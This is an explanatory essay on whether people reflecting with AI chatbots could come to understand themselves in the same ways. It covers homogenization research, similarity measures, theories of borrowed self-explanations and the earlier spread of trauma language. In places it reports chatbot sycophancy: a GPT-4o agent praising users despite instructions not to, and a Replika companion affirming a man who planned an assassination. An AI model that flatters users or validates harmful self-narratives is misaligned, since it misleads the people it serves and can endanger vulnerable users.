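# Could reflecting with AI make people understand themselves in the same ways?

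## What the question asks and how convergence would be measured

AI-mediated reflection is the use of a chatbot or an AI writing tool to interpret one's own feelings, behaviour, relationships or past. People have long done this with the help of diaries, friends, priests and therapists, which differed a good deal from one another. A few companies now run most of the chatbots people use for this. The question is whether a great many people, each reflecting in private, could end up explaining their lives with the same small set of ideas.

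In an invented example, three people ask a chatbot why they pull away whenever a partner gets close. One grew up with a father who drank. Another nursed a husband through a long illness and lost him at thirty-four. The third has two small children, works nights, and wants little more company after that. The chatbot asks each of them a few kind questions, and all three come away with "avoidant attachment", a psychological term for a habit of keeping partners at a distance, which people usually trace to childhood. The term may well fit one of them, and may even fit all three, but a single explanation has replaced three different ones.

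"Avoidant attachment" is used here as an explanatory template, a ready-made pattern for explaining a life. People used such templates long before chatbots. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) quotes the philosopher Regina Fabry, who holds that the stories people tell about themselves often depend on "narrative templates" common in their community. It is therefore normal for people to share some templates, and finding that they do is little evidence for the hypothesis, which concerns homogenization, a fall in the differences between people in a group or between their texts.

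### Four links

For private chats to add up to that, four things have to hold:

1. Many people use chatbots to interpret themselves.
2. The models produce similar explanations for different people.
3. People adopt those explanations and keep them.
4. Nothing else adds enough variety to offset the sameness.

If any one of these fails, at least the strong form of the hypothesis fails too. People might ask for an explanation, find it interesting and soon forget it. Or they might keep it, but the models' answers might vary as much as a group of friends' answers would.

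Whether the answers are alike depends partly on how the systems work. A large language model is the AI system behind a chatbot. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually tune it using people's judgements of its answers. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this kind of prediction favours the most probable continuation over unusual ones, and that the later tuning narrows the range of expression further. Some users have noticed similarities between their answers. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a study of people who asked ChatGPT to describe them and posted the results online, records one commenter's reply: "mine said the same thing—maybe we're all the same person". The comment was a joke and doesn't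 show how common such similarities are.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could either increase or reduce convergence. It is hard to prevent by instruction. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026), a turn-by-turn analysis of conversations from a trial of career reflection, found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o praised participants in half of its turns, although its instructions told it not to flatter. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user already believes would reinforce our three people's different stories. Osler worries about this case, in which users in effect train a chatbot to validate the story they prefer. A chatbot that tells all three how brave they have been would make their stories more alike.

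It is easy to forget that other influences could offset a pull towards sameness. People still have sisters who question what they say, and they read novels and argue with their partners. Chatbots may also add variety, since many now store what a user has told them and some let the user pick a personality. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that several assistants with different roles would expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant does. Whether these influences would cancel the pull depends on how strong they are relative to it, so showing that they exist isn't enough.

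### What exactly would converge

Osler distinguishes three things that tend to be grouped together as "knowing yourself". Self-knowledge is, broadly, factual information about oneself. Self-understanding is how a person interprets those facts, their own actions and who they are. A self-narrative is the story a person constructs about who they are and who they are becoming. The widow in the example knows that she has ended two relationships since her husband died. She may understand this as fear of another loss. Her self-narrative might be that she used to trust life and is slowly learning to again. Osler points out that the three influence one another, since a person's story also affects which facts they pay attention to.

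The hypothesis is mainly about how people understand themselves and tell their life stories. People with different facts about their lives can still interpret those facts in the same way. This might happen because the interpretation seemed right to them, or because they gave the chatbot authority over a central part of their story, which philosophers call narrative deference.

There is a second distinction to make, and most of the confusion in this area comes from skipping it. Four different things can become more alike across a group:

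- Style: the wording, rhythm and tone of what people write.
- Ideas: the points, examples and themes they put into a text.
- Opinions: what they believe about the world, for instance whether social media does more harm than good.
- Self-understanding: how they explain themselves to themselves.

People could converge in their wording, their arguments, their beliefs or their understanding of themselves. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next, because a person can change in one way without changing in the other. Someone may let a model polish a paragraph but keep every claim in it. Someone else may accept a suggested argument to finish an essay without believing it. A person may also sincerely change their mind about social media without changing how they understand their childhood.

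Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. The software logged every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the model's text from the writer's own. The added likeness came mainly from the model's text. The text that people typed themselves did not change, so the experiment gives no evidence that the writers themselves became more alike.

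Sourati and colleagues make a similar distinction between language, perspective and reasoning, but they are more willing to infer changes in one from changes in another. They argue that variation in expression reflects deeper differences in thought and culture, so a loss of variation in expression suggests a loss of those differences too. This inference is reasonable for unaided writing. It is weaker when a model does some of the wording, because the text is then no longer a good sign of what its author thinks, and people could sound identical while thinking as differently as before.

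Style and self-description sometimes overlap. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined personal narratives rewritten by language models, and reports that the rewrites converge both in style and in how narrators position themselves towards their own experience. Even changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" makes the speaker sound slightly more distant from the crying. Rewriting experiments on text alone can't show whether a person who reads the second version then feels more distant.

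### Pairwise similarity

Researchers who study homogenization usually measure how alike a set of texts is by average pairwise similarity. They score how similar each text is to every other, then take the mean. In an invented example, three people, A, B and C, each write a paragraph on why they pull away from partners, first alone and then with AI help. A computer scores each pair of paragraphs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

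| Pair | Written alone | Written with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The mean has doubled, so the set has become more homogeneous. A set of *n* texts makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three texts and 1,035 for forty-six. Padmakumar and He compute the same quantity by averaging each essay's similarity to every other essay on the same topic, then averaging those results over the essays. Keeping to one topic matters because essays on divorce will be more alike than essays on mixed topics, whoever wrote them.

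Real differences are much smaller than the invented ones. When Padmakumar and He compared essays by their main points, the score was 0.1536 for people writing alone and 0.1660 for people writing with InstructGPT, a rise of about 8 per cent. For people writing with GPT-3, which was not tuned on human feedback, the score was 0.1578, not significantly different from the score for writing alone.

Different patterns of similarity can also produce the same mean. If A and B had become nearly identical, with a score of 0.90, while C scored 0.15 with each of them, the mean would again be 0.40. Distinguishing a population that is converging as a whole from one that is splitting into groups therefore requires the full distribution of scores.

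Measured convergence also depends on what the computer compares. A common measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It would score "My dad taught me not to need anyone" and "Childhood made me keep partners at arm's length" as nearly unrelated, though the explanation is much the same. It would score "I leave because I am afraid" and "I leave because I am bored" as very similar. Word diversity and idea diversity can therefore move in opposite directions. Measures that compare meanings help somewhat. Padmakumar and He also used one of these, and had a language model reduce each essay to its key points before comparing them. Summarizing this way may remove differences that a human reader would have noticed.

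The natural way to measure convergence in self-understanding would be to compare the explanations people give of themselves. Human coders could read each account and note the cause the writer gives, any label they use and what they think should follow. Two accounts would count as alike if these matched, even if the wording differed.

### Which evidence bears on what

Researchers can use surveys and usage logs to measure how many people reflect with chatbots. To learn whether the answers are alike, they can put the same personal question to several models, or different people's questions to one model, and score the results. To learn whether people adopt those answers, they need experiments that give someone a psychological label and track the effects, or that test whether users take on a chatbot's opinions. Trauma and attachment language spread before chatbots, which shows that a population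 can pick up shared explanations without AI. Some convergence after ChatGPT might therefore have happened anyway.

Large collections of personal writing involve all four links at once. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 allows a natural experiment, in which researchers compare writing from before and after an event they didn't control. If forum posts about relationships grew more alike after the release, that would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the writers had changed or had only used a chatbot to write their posts.

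### A direct test, and the nearest things to one

A direct test would compare how people's accounts of themselves change over time with and without chatbot use. Several hundred volunteers would first write, without help, about why they act as they do in some part of their lives. Researchers would then randomly assign some of them to discuss it with a chatbot for a few weeks, and others to answer the same questions on a form. Everyone would write again without help at the end of those weeks and some months later. If the chatbot group's explanations converged more than the other group's and stayed similar, that would support both the claim that models offer similar explanations and the claim that people adopt them. Adding a group whose members used different models would show how much the convergence depends on everyone using the same one.

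Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest study is a short experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. In it, 92 adults in the United States rated themselves on twenty personality traits, chatted with GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes, and rated themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, while the rest discussed topics such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Among the 46 people who discussed personal topics, the mean distance between two people's self-ratings fell from 5.319 to 5.065. This distance is the sum of the gaps on all twenty traits, so the average gap per trait fell from about 26.6 to 25.3 points on a 100-point slider.

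The movement is small and in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it has other possible explanations. Everyone in the experiment chatted with the AI, so there is no comparison group that only filled in the questionnaire twice. A pleasant conversation could have led everyone to rate themselves higher on nice traits and lower on nasty ones, which would make their ratings more alike even if no one had adopted anything from the model. The statistical test also treats the 1,035 pairs as independent observations, though they come from 46 people who each appear in 45 pairs, and this makes the result look more certain than it is. However, Li and colleagues found that self-ratings moved significantly towards GPT-4o's ratings of itself only when the topics were personal, which counts against the change being only questionnaire noise.

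The experiment doesn't address how people explain themselves. Only 13 of the 1,919 turns of conversation mentioned any of the measured traits, and 33 of the 46 people noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The chat may have influenced them, but it didn't give them a term like "avoidant attachment" to explain themselves with. The second rating came straight after the chat, so whether the shift lasted is unknown.

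The career trial that Nepal and colleagues examined comes closer in design. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with the GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions on a plain form, and the researchers surveyed them again a month later. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked with the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. This result doesn't fit the assumption that a chatbot gives people a settled story. The trial measured outcomes such as commitment, doubt and wellbeing person by person. The same design would test convergence if everyone also wrote an account of themselves, alone, at the start and at the end.

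Other studies offer other parts of a method for measuring convergence. *The House with a Million Windows* (2026) compares 32 pairs of personal stories from before and after people used a piece of AI interactive fiction, which shows that such accounts are easy enough to collect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week randomized trial. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked loneliness among more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year.

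Part of the gap may come from what researchers tend to study. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, and found that 59 treated the self as a set of psychological needs and capabilities, such as confidence in one's own skills. Only 30 treated it as a life story, making this the smallest of the review's six groups.

Even in a well-funded direct test, people in the comparison group could go home and ask ChatGPT the same question, or hear its answer from a friend who did. Both would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Hearing the answer from a friend is also one of the ways a shared explanation would spread through a population.

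## Theories of how borrowed explanations shape a person, with a simple population model

People borrowed explanations of themselves from doctors, novels and talk shows long before chatbots existed. Philosophers and psychologists have several theories about how this affects a person, and only some imply that people who borrow from the same source will become more alike.

### How a label changes the people it describes

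Unlike a metal, a person can learn how experts classify them and what people in that category are supposed to be like, and begin to fit the description or resist it. The experts then find that the people they described have changed, so they revise the description. The philosopher Ian Hacking named this the looping effect, and his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* describes its best-known case.

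Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality in unhappy patients, who at first showed the symptoms the psychiatrists expected, with two or three personalities each. Then the symptoms grew stranger. Within a decade patients had an average of 17 personalities, this had become part of the standard description, and therapists were drawing out more. Psychiatrists also looked for a cause and settled on sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patient had supposedly repressed. Patients then retrieved memories that fit this explanation. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

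Hacking divides the loop into five parts: a classification, the people it covers, institutions, a body of accepted knowledge, and the experts who produce and judge that knowledge. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, an annual conference, weekend training for therapists and daytime television. Someone who asks a chatbot why they pull away from partners may, in a single evening, get the classification, the accepted facts about it and something like an expert's verdict from the same product.

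A label can have these effects whether or not it is true. Hacking thinks there were no multiple personalities in 1955, but he rests his argument on a weaker claim that believers and sceptics can both accept. In 1955 nobody experienced themselves as a multiple personality, or dealt with their family and employer as one, and by 1985 people did. He makes the same claim about high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that people with it existed in 1950 and only lacked the description to live by.

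Hacking doesn't measure whether looping makes people more alike, and his case seems to offer evidence both ways. The patients came to share one explanation for their unhappiness, but their symptoms became more extravagant. The experts also disagreed. Hacking mentions a doctor in Ontario who, when a patient announced that she had multiple personality, asked to see her health insurance card and said that the person named on it was the only one in treatment. A patient convinced by this doctor would probably become a very different person from one treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis. Disagreement among experts therefore keeps some variety in a population. A handful of chatbots would preserve less of that variety if their answers are alike, and researchers can test whether they are.

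People can also change how they are classified. Doctors in the late nineteenth century made homosexuality a medical condition, and the gay pride movement later took control of the classification away from them. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) describes a gentler case. Carvings at Persepolis show subject peoples bringing tribute to the Persian king, and according to the guidebook Hacking quotes, craftsmen tried to bring finer work every year. This changed what the empire knew them for.

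Hacking also notes a rival view, that treatments rather than ideas change people. Multiple personality patients in the 1980s had therapists working on them, while someone who reads three paragraphs from a chatbot about avoidant attachment gets the idea with very little of the treatment. If the rival view is right, multiple personality is a poor guide to how a chatbot can change people.

### Where life stories come from

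Psychologists call the story a person tells about themselves their narrative identity. In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams (2022) recalls arriving at the idea in 1982, after a seminar in which he and his students read the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson but couldn't say what an "identity" would look like if they could see one. He decided that it would look like a story, since a story can connect a past to a future and hold a person's different roles together. He now criticizes his early work for treating these stories as if they were already complete inside people's heads, and for playing down what other people and the culture contribute to them.

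He moved towards that view because of his own data. His team interviewed middle-aged Americans who were unusually committed to helping the next generation, among them prize-winning teachers and community volunteers, and compared their life stories with those of less committed adults. The more committed adults more often told a story in which they were lucky early in life, noticed that others were suffering, formed firm values, went through bad times that led to something good, and hoped to go on helping people. When McAdams presented this in the Netherlands around 2000, a woman in the audience told him that the stories sounded "so American", and he later concluded that she was probably right.

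McAdams now describes culture as a menu from which people pick the images and themes that seem to fit their lives. He thinks this redemptive plot is so prominent in American culture that it can crowd out stories that would serve some people better, especially people whose lives don't follow the usual timetable. Fabry is more critical of dominant plots, which she calls master plots. She argues that they contribute to the oppression of people whose identities a society already undermines. Her example is the plot in which a life is expected to include having children. A woman who never wanted children may have to begin her story by explaining why.

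People can use the same plot to describe very different lives. McAdams (2006), in *Moral Personality, Generativity, and the Redemptive Self*, traces the redemptive plot to Puritan accounts of atonement, Benjamin Franklin's story of getting on in the world, the narratives of people who escaped slavery, and twelve-step recovery programmes. A researcher who coded these stories only for suffering followed by growth would score them as alike, but coding for the kind of suffering would show their differences. Any finding that life stories have converged therefore depends on which features the researcher codes.

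In the 2006 paper, McAdams also argues that culture has modest effects on how people express their broad traits, stronger effects on their goals and values, and its deepest effects on their life stories. If chatbots influence people as culture does, they should make people most alike in their life stories. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-ratings moved closer together after a chat with GPT-4o, but those ratings were of traits, which may be where the effect is weakest. McAdams is writing about lifelong influences, though, and the chats lasted minutes.

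### When the right concept is missing

A borrowed explanation can also fill a gap instead of replacing an explanation the person already had. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), argues that people who lack a concept for an important experience can't fully understand it or explain it to others. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. Other women had similar stories, and a group of them came up with the term "sexual harassment".

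Before that, a woman in Wood's position might have told herself that she had been too friendly, that he was only flirting, or that she had no sense of humour. Afterwards many women could give the same, better explanation, so their accounts varied less but they understood their experience better. Osler describes a similar case, in which women used symptom-tracking apps to work out, with their doctors, that they had endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. Those women were better off with a shared diagnosis than with a wider range of wrong ideas about their pain.

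A new concept can also add variety by giving everyone another explanation to choose from. Someone who had always thought they were lazy can now wonder whether they are depressed. Whether a group's self-explanations become more varied or more alike depends on how many people adopt the concept and whether it fits them.

Fricker's argument supports chatbots less than it first appears to. On her account, concepts are missing because some groups have little say in making the shared ones, and the women at Cornell filled one such gap by comparing their experiences. A chatbot can give people a term that is already in its training text, which may greatly help someone who has never heard it. It is much less clear how thousands of people, each talking to a chatbot alone, would notice that they share an experience that has no name yet.

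### What a chatbot adds

Osler raises three worries that are specific to chatbots. She writes about individual users, but each worry also implies something about a population.

People confide in chatbots partly because chatbots don't seem to judge them, yet developers train these systems on text full of prejudice, particularly about race and gender. Osler suggests that chatbots may nudge people from marginalized communities towards stories about themselves that match what the dominant culture expects. If chatbots nudge many users towards the same norms, those users' stories should converge.

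Another is narrative deference, a term Osler takes from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne. For instance, a person whose memory has been damaged by illness or trauma may give a relative's account of what happened more authority than their own. As Osler concedes, a chatbot wasn't there, so it can't supply missing memories, but it can offer an interpretation. She thinks users may be tempted to accept this because a chatbot feels like another person while also seeming impartial and widely read. Deference moves each user towards their own chatbot's account, which produces convergence if the accounts are alike.

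Osler, writing about step counters and sleep trackers, discusses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasant feeling of having understood something encourages people to stop inquiring, and that it can come without real understanding. This feeling could also make deference last. The explanation "avoidant attachment" may well produce it, and a person who has felt it has less reason to consider the night shifts.

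Her remaining worry is the opposite, that sycophancy, described earlier, may give users too much control over their own story. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot companion had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. The case is extreme, but it is one of divergence, since the chatbot helped him hold on to a story about himself that almost nobody else would have told.

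In the worries about hidden norms and deference, the user is rather passive. Anthony Longo and Olya Kudina object to this kind of picture in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. They collect cases in which people asked ChatGPT to describe them and then argued with the result. One man found his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". ChatGPT described another as a photographer, and he had to tell it he was a writer. A commenter on Reddit pointed out that a flattering description of one user fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". Longo and Kudina think people understand themselves better through such corrections, and that posting the descriptions lets others test them.

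These are anecdotes from people who chose to write about the experience, and such people are probably more critical than most. They also corrected mistakes that are easy to notice, such as being described as a photographer when they weren't one. It is harder to notice that an explanation that feels right would also have felt right to other people, unless somebody else posts the explanation they received.

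### When the answers become training text

In Hacking's example, the loop closed because psychiatrists saw their changed patients and rewrote the description. Sourati and colleagues propose how something similar could happen with language models. The models tend to produce common ways of putting things, and people who use them for writing and thinking begin to pick these up in their ordinary speech and writing. Developers also increasingly train new models on text generated by existing ones, because paying people to produce training data is expensive. Narrow training text leads to narrow answers, which shape what people expect good writing or good reasoning to be. A small extension of their proposal is that text by people who have picked up a model's habits also ends up in the training data.

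They liken this to an echo chamber on a much larger scale. Even a small, closed group can develop some differences of its own because its members have had different lives, but a system that nearly everyone uses could prevent those differences. It could also affect people who don't use it. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Zhivar Sourati saying that he would feel pressure to fall in line if many people around him spoke and thought in a certain way.

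The published version of the argument, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, is an opinion paper, as Grimmett notes. Sourati and colleagues can cite experiments to support the claim that training on synthetic text reduces variety, but they say that longitudinal studies of long-term effects on how people think are lacking. The loop could also be weak, because developers can select their training data and people keep writing about their own experiences. The argument is mostly about expression and reasoning in general, so applying it to how people explain their own lives requires another assumption.

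### A simple model

These arguments support different conclusions, and the following calculation illustrates how their effects could combine. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for how people explain themselves.

Suppose that a self-view is a single number, for instance how far someone traces their trouble with closeness to their childhood. Across a group these numbers have a variance of 1, variance being the average squared distance from the group's mean. (The average squared gap between two people picked at random is twice the variance, so this is closely related to the pairwise measures described earlier.) Each person then asks a chatbot, which gives an account with its own number. The person ends up with a weighted average of the two. Three quantities matter:

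- *w*, the weight that people give to the chatbot's account, from 0 to 1.
- *t*², the variance of the chatbot's accounts across users. It is 0 if everyone gets the same answer.
- *r*, the correlation between a user's own view and the account they get. It is high if the chatbot tailors its answers to what users already think.

The variance of users' views afterwards is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*t*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rt*

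The first term is the variance that remains from people's own differences. The second is the variance that the chatbot adds, and the third comes from tailored answers, which preserve some of the differences that users brought. With *w* = 0.3, *t*² = 0.2 and *r* = 0, the total is 0.49 + 0.018 + 0 = 0.508, so giving the chatbot a weight of 0.3 removes about half of the variance. If *r* is 0.8, the third term adds 0.150 and the total is 0.658.

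| What the chatbot does (*w* = 0.3 throughout) | *t*² | *r* | Users' variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same account | 0 | n/a | 0.490 |
| Gives slightly varied accounts, unrelated to the user's view | 0.2 | 0 | 0.508 |
| Gives slightly varied accounts, tailored to the user's view | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.658 |
| Gives accounts as varied as the users, tailored to them | 1 | 0.8 | 0.916 |
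| Repeats the user's own view | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Exaggerates the user's own view by a fifth | 1.44 | 1 | 1.124 |

The first two rows hardly differ, so when answers have nothing to do with the user, it makes little difference whether they are identical or slightly varied. The result then depends almost entirely on the weight. At *w* = 0.1 the second row would be 0.812. Experiments on whether people adopt a chatbot's views therefore matter at least as much here as tests of how similar the answers are.

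Tailoring can disappear without the user knowing. Osler retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Clowes about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company changes its subscription plans, and the free version replaces his places with popular tourist spots. This is a drop in *r*, and if it happened to everyone who used the app, their lists would suddenly become more alike.

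The fourth row could describe a good friend, who knows the user well and whose views vary as much as anyone's. Friends also make people slightly more alike. For a person who used to ask a friend and now asks a chatbot, the baseline should therefore be 0.916 rather than 1, which makes the drop to 0.658 smaller.

The last two rows bear on Osler's worry about obliging chatbots. A chatbot that only agrees with people leaves the variance unchanged. To increase the variance, it has to make their stories more extreme, as perhaps happened with Chail.

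If each new generation of models gave narrower answers, as the feedback argument suggests, *t*² would shrink towards 0. Starting from the second row, this could lower the figure for users by only another 0.018. Starting from the third, it would lower it from 0.658 to 0.490, so feedback would have a larger effect where chatbots still tailor their answers.

Not everyone uses a chatbot, of course. Let a share *p* of the population use one, and let *V* be the variance among users afterwards. Their mean may also have moved, by an amount *d*, because the chatbot's typical account differs from what people typically believed. The variance of the whole population is then

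*pV* + (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

The last term is the gap that has opened between users and everyone else. With *V* = 0.508 the results are as follows.

| Share using the chatbot | Variance if *d* = 0.3 | Variance if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.959 | 1.041 |
| 50% | 0.777 | 1.004 |
| 90% | 0.565 | 0.647 |

At 10 per cent use and a small shift, users have lost half of their variety, but the population has lost only 4 per cent, which a survey could easily miss. With a large shift, the population looks slightly more varied at first. At 50 per cent use its variety looks unchanged, although the half who are users now think much more alike. The population's variety falls late, when few non-users are left.

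However, if users give the chatbot a weight of 0.3, a shift of 1 would require its typical account to lie more than three standard deviations from the typical person's view. At the same weight, a shift of 0.3 requires a distance of one standard deviation, which is more plausible. If convergence doesn't appear, low use is therefore a more plausible reason than a gap between users and non-users that happens to cancel it. The social pressure Sourati describes would also make the two groups more alike, since some non-users would pick up the chatbot's account from their friends.

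The calculation leaves out parts of the theories. People don't always average: someone may accept "avoidant attachment" whole or laugh at it, and a population that did this would split into separate groups. A single number also can't represent Fricker's case, in which a person gains a way of describing themselves that they didn't have before.

It also covers only one round of asking. If everyone in the second row came back and got a fresh account, again unrelated to their own view, the variance would fall from 0.508 to 0.267. But between rounds people would divorce, change jobs, have children and fall out with family, which would make their stories differ again. These events would have to add 0.492 to the variance between one round and the next, about half of the starting variance, to bring the group back to where it began.

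## How trauma and attachment language spread before chatbots

The model above depends heavily on how much weight people give to outside explanations of themselves. We can't get a figure for that weight from history, but there are several cases in which a large population picked up a new way of explaining itself from books, newspapers and screens, and researchers have studied some of them closely.

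### Psychoanalysis in France

In the 1950s the social psychologist Serge Moscovici studied how Freud's ideas changed as they spread beyond the clinic in France. For *La psychanalyse, son image et son public* (1961) he questioned more than 2,000 people and analysed some 1,600 press articles. He found that people who had never read Freud used his terms to explain their relatives and colleagues. They kept a simplified model in which the unconscious pushes against the conscious mind, repression holds it down, and a "complex" results. They mostly dropped the libido, and with it the sexual theory at the centre of Freud's work.

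Moscovici described two processes behind this. In anchoring, people fit an unfamiliar idea into a category they already have, as when they saw a session with an analyst as a kind of confession. In objectification, they turn an abstraction into a thing, as when they came to treat a complex as something a person could have, like a physical ailment.

French publications disagreed about psychoanalysis. Mass-circulation papers reported its ideas with some detachment, Catholic writers accepted what they could reconcile with their faith, and Communist writers attacked all of it as an American import. As a result, people came to share a vocabulary but interpreted it differently according to their religion and politics. This variety depended on rival publications having their own readers.

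Shared explanations can also go out of fashion. Haslam and McGrath (2020) point out in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma* that psychoanalytic ideas rose and then declined in English-speaking countries. They think this must have changed how much people blame their childhoods and their parents, though they cite no measurements of that change.

### How "trauma" widened

Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the widening of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of cases, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. People later applied the word to behavior in offices, which was horizontal creep, and to single incidents, which was vertical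 creep.

"Trauma" has crept in both directions. The word comes from the Greek for "wound", and doctors used it only for bodily injuries until the late nineteenth century, when Freud and the French psychologist Pierre Janet extended it to the mind. The new sense caught on slowly. Haslam and McGrath found at least 76 uses of "trauma" and related words in the 1952 first edition of the DSM, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, nearly all of them about head injuries.

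The vertical creep came later. In 1980 the DSM introduced post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and required an event "outside the range of usual human experience", which excluded bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict. The 1987 and 1994 editions gave more weight to the person's distress and also counted events that had happened to someone else. Haslam and McGrath cite a 2001 estimate that 89.6 per cent of Americans had experienced a trauma under the definition then in force. The 2013 edition reversed one of these extensions by no longer counting events that had happened to strangers.

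Psychiatrists haven't loosened all their definitions, however. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the DSM. Later editions did not generally produce more diagnoses, although the definitions of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and a few other conditions had clearly expanded.

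As the concept of trauma has widened, people can apply the word to more kinds of experience. A woman whose husband was unfaithful, a man who hated graduate school and a survivor of a car crash can all now say they went through a trauma. Haslam and McGrath worry that this hides real differences between events, because a person could also describe the same episode as a crisis, a tragic mistake or something they learned from.

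### Measuring the change in texts

Researchers look for concept creep in large collections of text, most simply by counting how often a word appears. "Trauma" became about three times as common in Google's collection of scanned books between 1970 and 2000. In a broad sample of American speech and writing, it was about three times as common in the mid-2010s as in the early 1990s. In the abstracts of psychology articles, it was almost 25 times as common in 2018 as in the 1970s. The rise in books was steady, which counts against the idea that the new diagnosis of 1980 started it.

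A word can become more common without changing its meaning, so researchers also measure how varied its contexts are. A program represents each use of the word by the words around it, then calculates how similar the uses are to one another on average. From the 1980s to the 2010s, the uses of "trauma" in psychology abstracts became less similar. The word appeared less often near "physical" and more often near "psychological", "stress" and "sexual".

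The contexts became more varied because writers applied one word to more kinds of experience. This doesn't mean that people became more varied. If the people who had those experiences also adopted the word, their explanations of themselves could have become more alike at the same time.

Vertical creep is harder to detect. In *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of English words a severity score by adding together existing ratings of how unpleasant and how emotionally intense each word is. "Murder" scores 13.76 and "calm" scores 3.78. They then took the words within five places of "trauma" in 825,628 psychology abstracts and averaged their scores for each year. The average fell between 1974 and 2017, as the theory predicts, but the trend was slight. Time accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between years, or 12 per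 cent when the researchers counted only nouns.

Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, applied the same method to two more words, using psychology abstracts and a general collection of American books, newspapers, magazines and speech, both from 1970 to 2018. They expected the same result, but severity rose for both words in both collections. In the abstracts, the word that most often appeared near "anxiety" was "test" in the 1970s and "depression" from the 1980s. "Disorder" and "symptom" later became common near it too. Xiao and colleagues conclude that writers had come to treat anxiety and depression more as illnesses.

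Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. "Depression" is one of the most severe words that often appear near "anxiety", and "anxiety" is one of the most severe that often appear near "depression". As writers mention the two together more often, both words' scores go up, even if nobody's idea of either has changed.

Two years later, in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025) repeated the analysis on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. Only "depression" became more severe, and that trend disappeared once they allowed for how closely each passage was related to mental health. "Depression" can mean an economic slump or an area of low pressure as well as an illness, so the word looks more severe when a larger share of its uses are psychiatric.

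| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American texts | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | Severity fell slightly | Not tested in these studies | No clear change |
| Anxiety | Rose strongly | Rose slightly | No clear change |
| Depression | Rose slightly | Rose | Rose, until adjusted for context |

The disagreement over "trauma" may be partly due to sample size. The newspaper sample contained 1,559 uses of the word, compared with more than 25,000 in the abstracts, so Pisl and colleagues could easily have missed a decline as small as the one Baes and colleagues found. Psychologists may also have changed how they used the word while journalists didn't. There is good evidence that "trauma" has spread to new kinds of experience, but the evidence that it has come to mean something milder is weak, at least outside academic psychology.

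The newspaper study by Pisl and colleagues also followed eight everyday words for unhappy feelings, including "fear", "sad", "worried" and "grief", and all eight moved closer to the language of mental health. This less noticed result may matter more for the question of how people explain themselves. It shows a change in how journalists write about ordinary unhappiness, and their readers learn at least partly from that writing.

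People who share a word may disagree about what it covers. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) asked people whether situations in short descriptions were examples of a concept. One description, for trauma, was of fifteen-year-old Danny, who has moved to another state and finds it hard to make friends. People who took a broad view of one concept tended to take a broad view of others, and they were somewhat more likely to be liberal, female and concerned for others.

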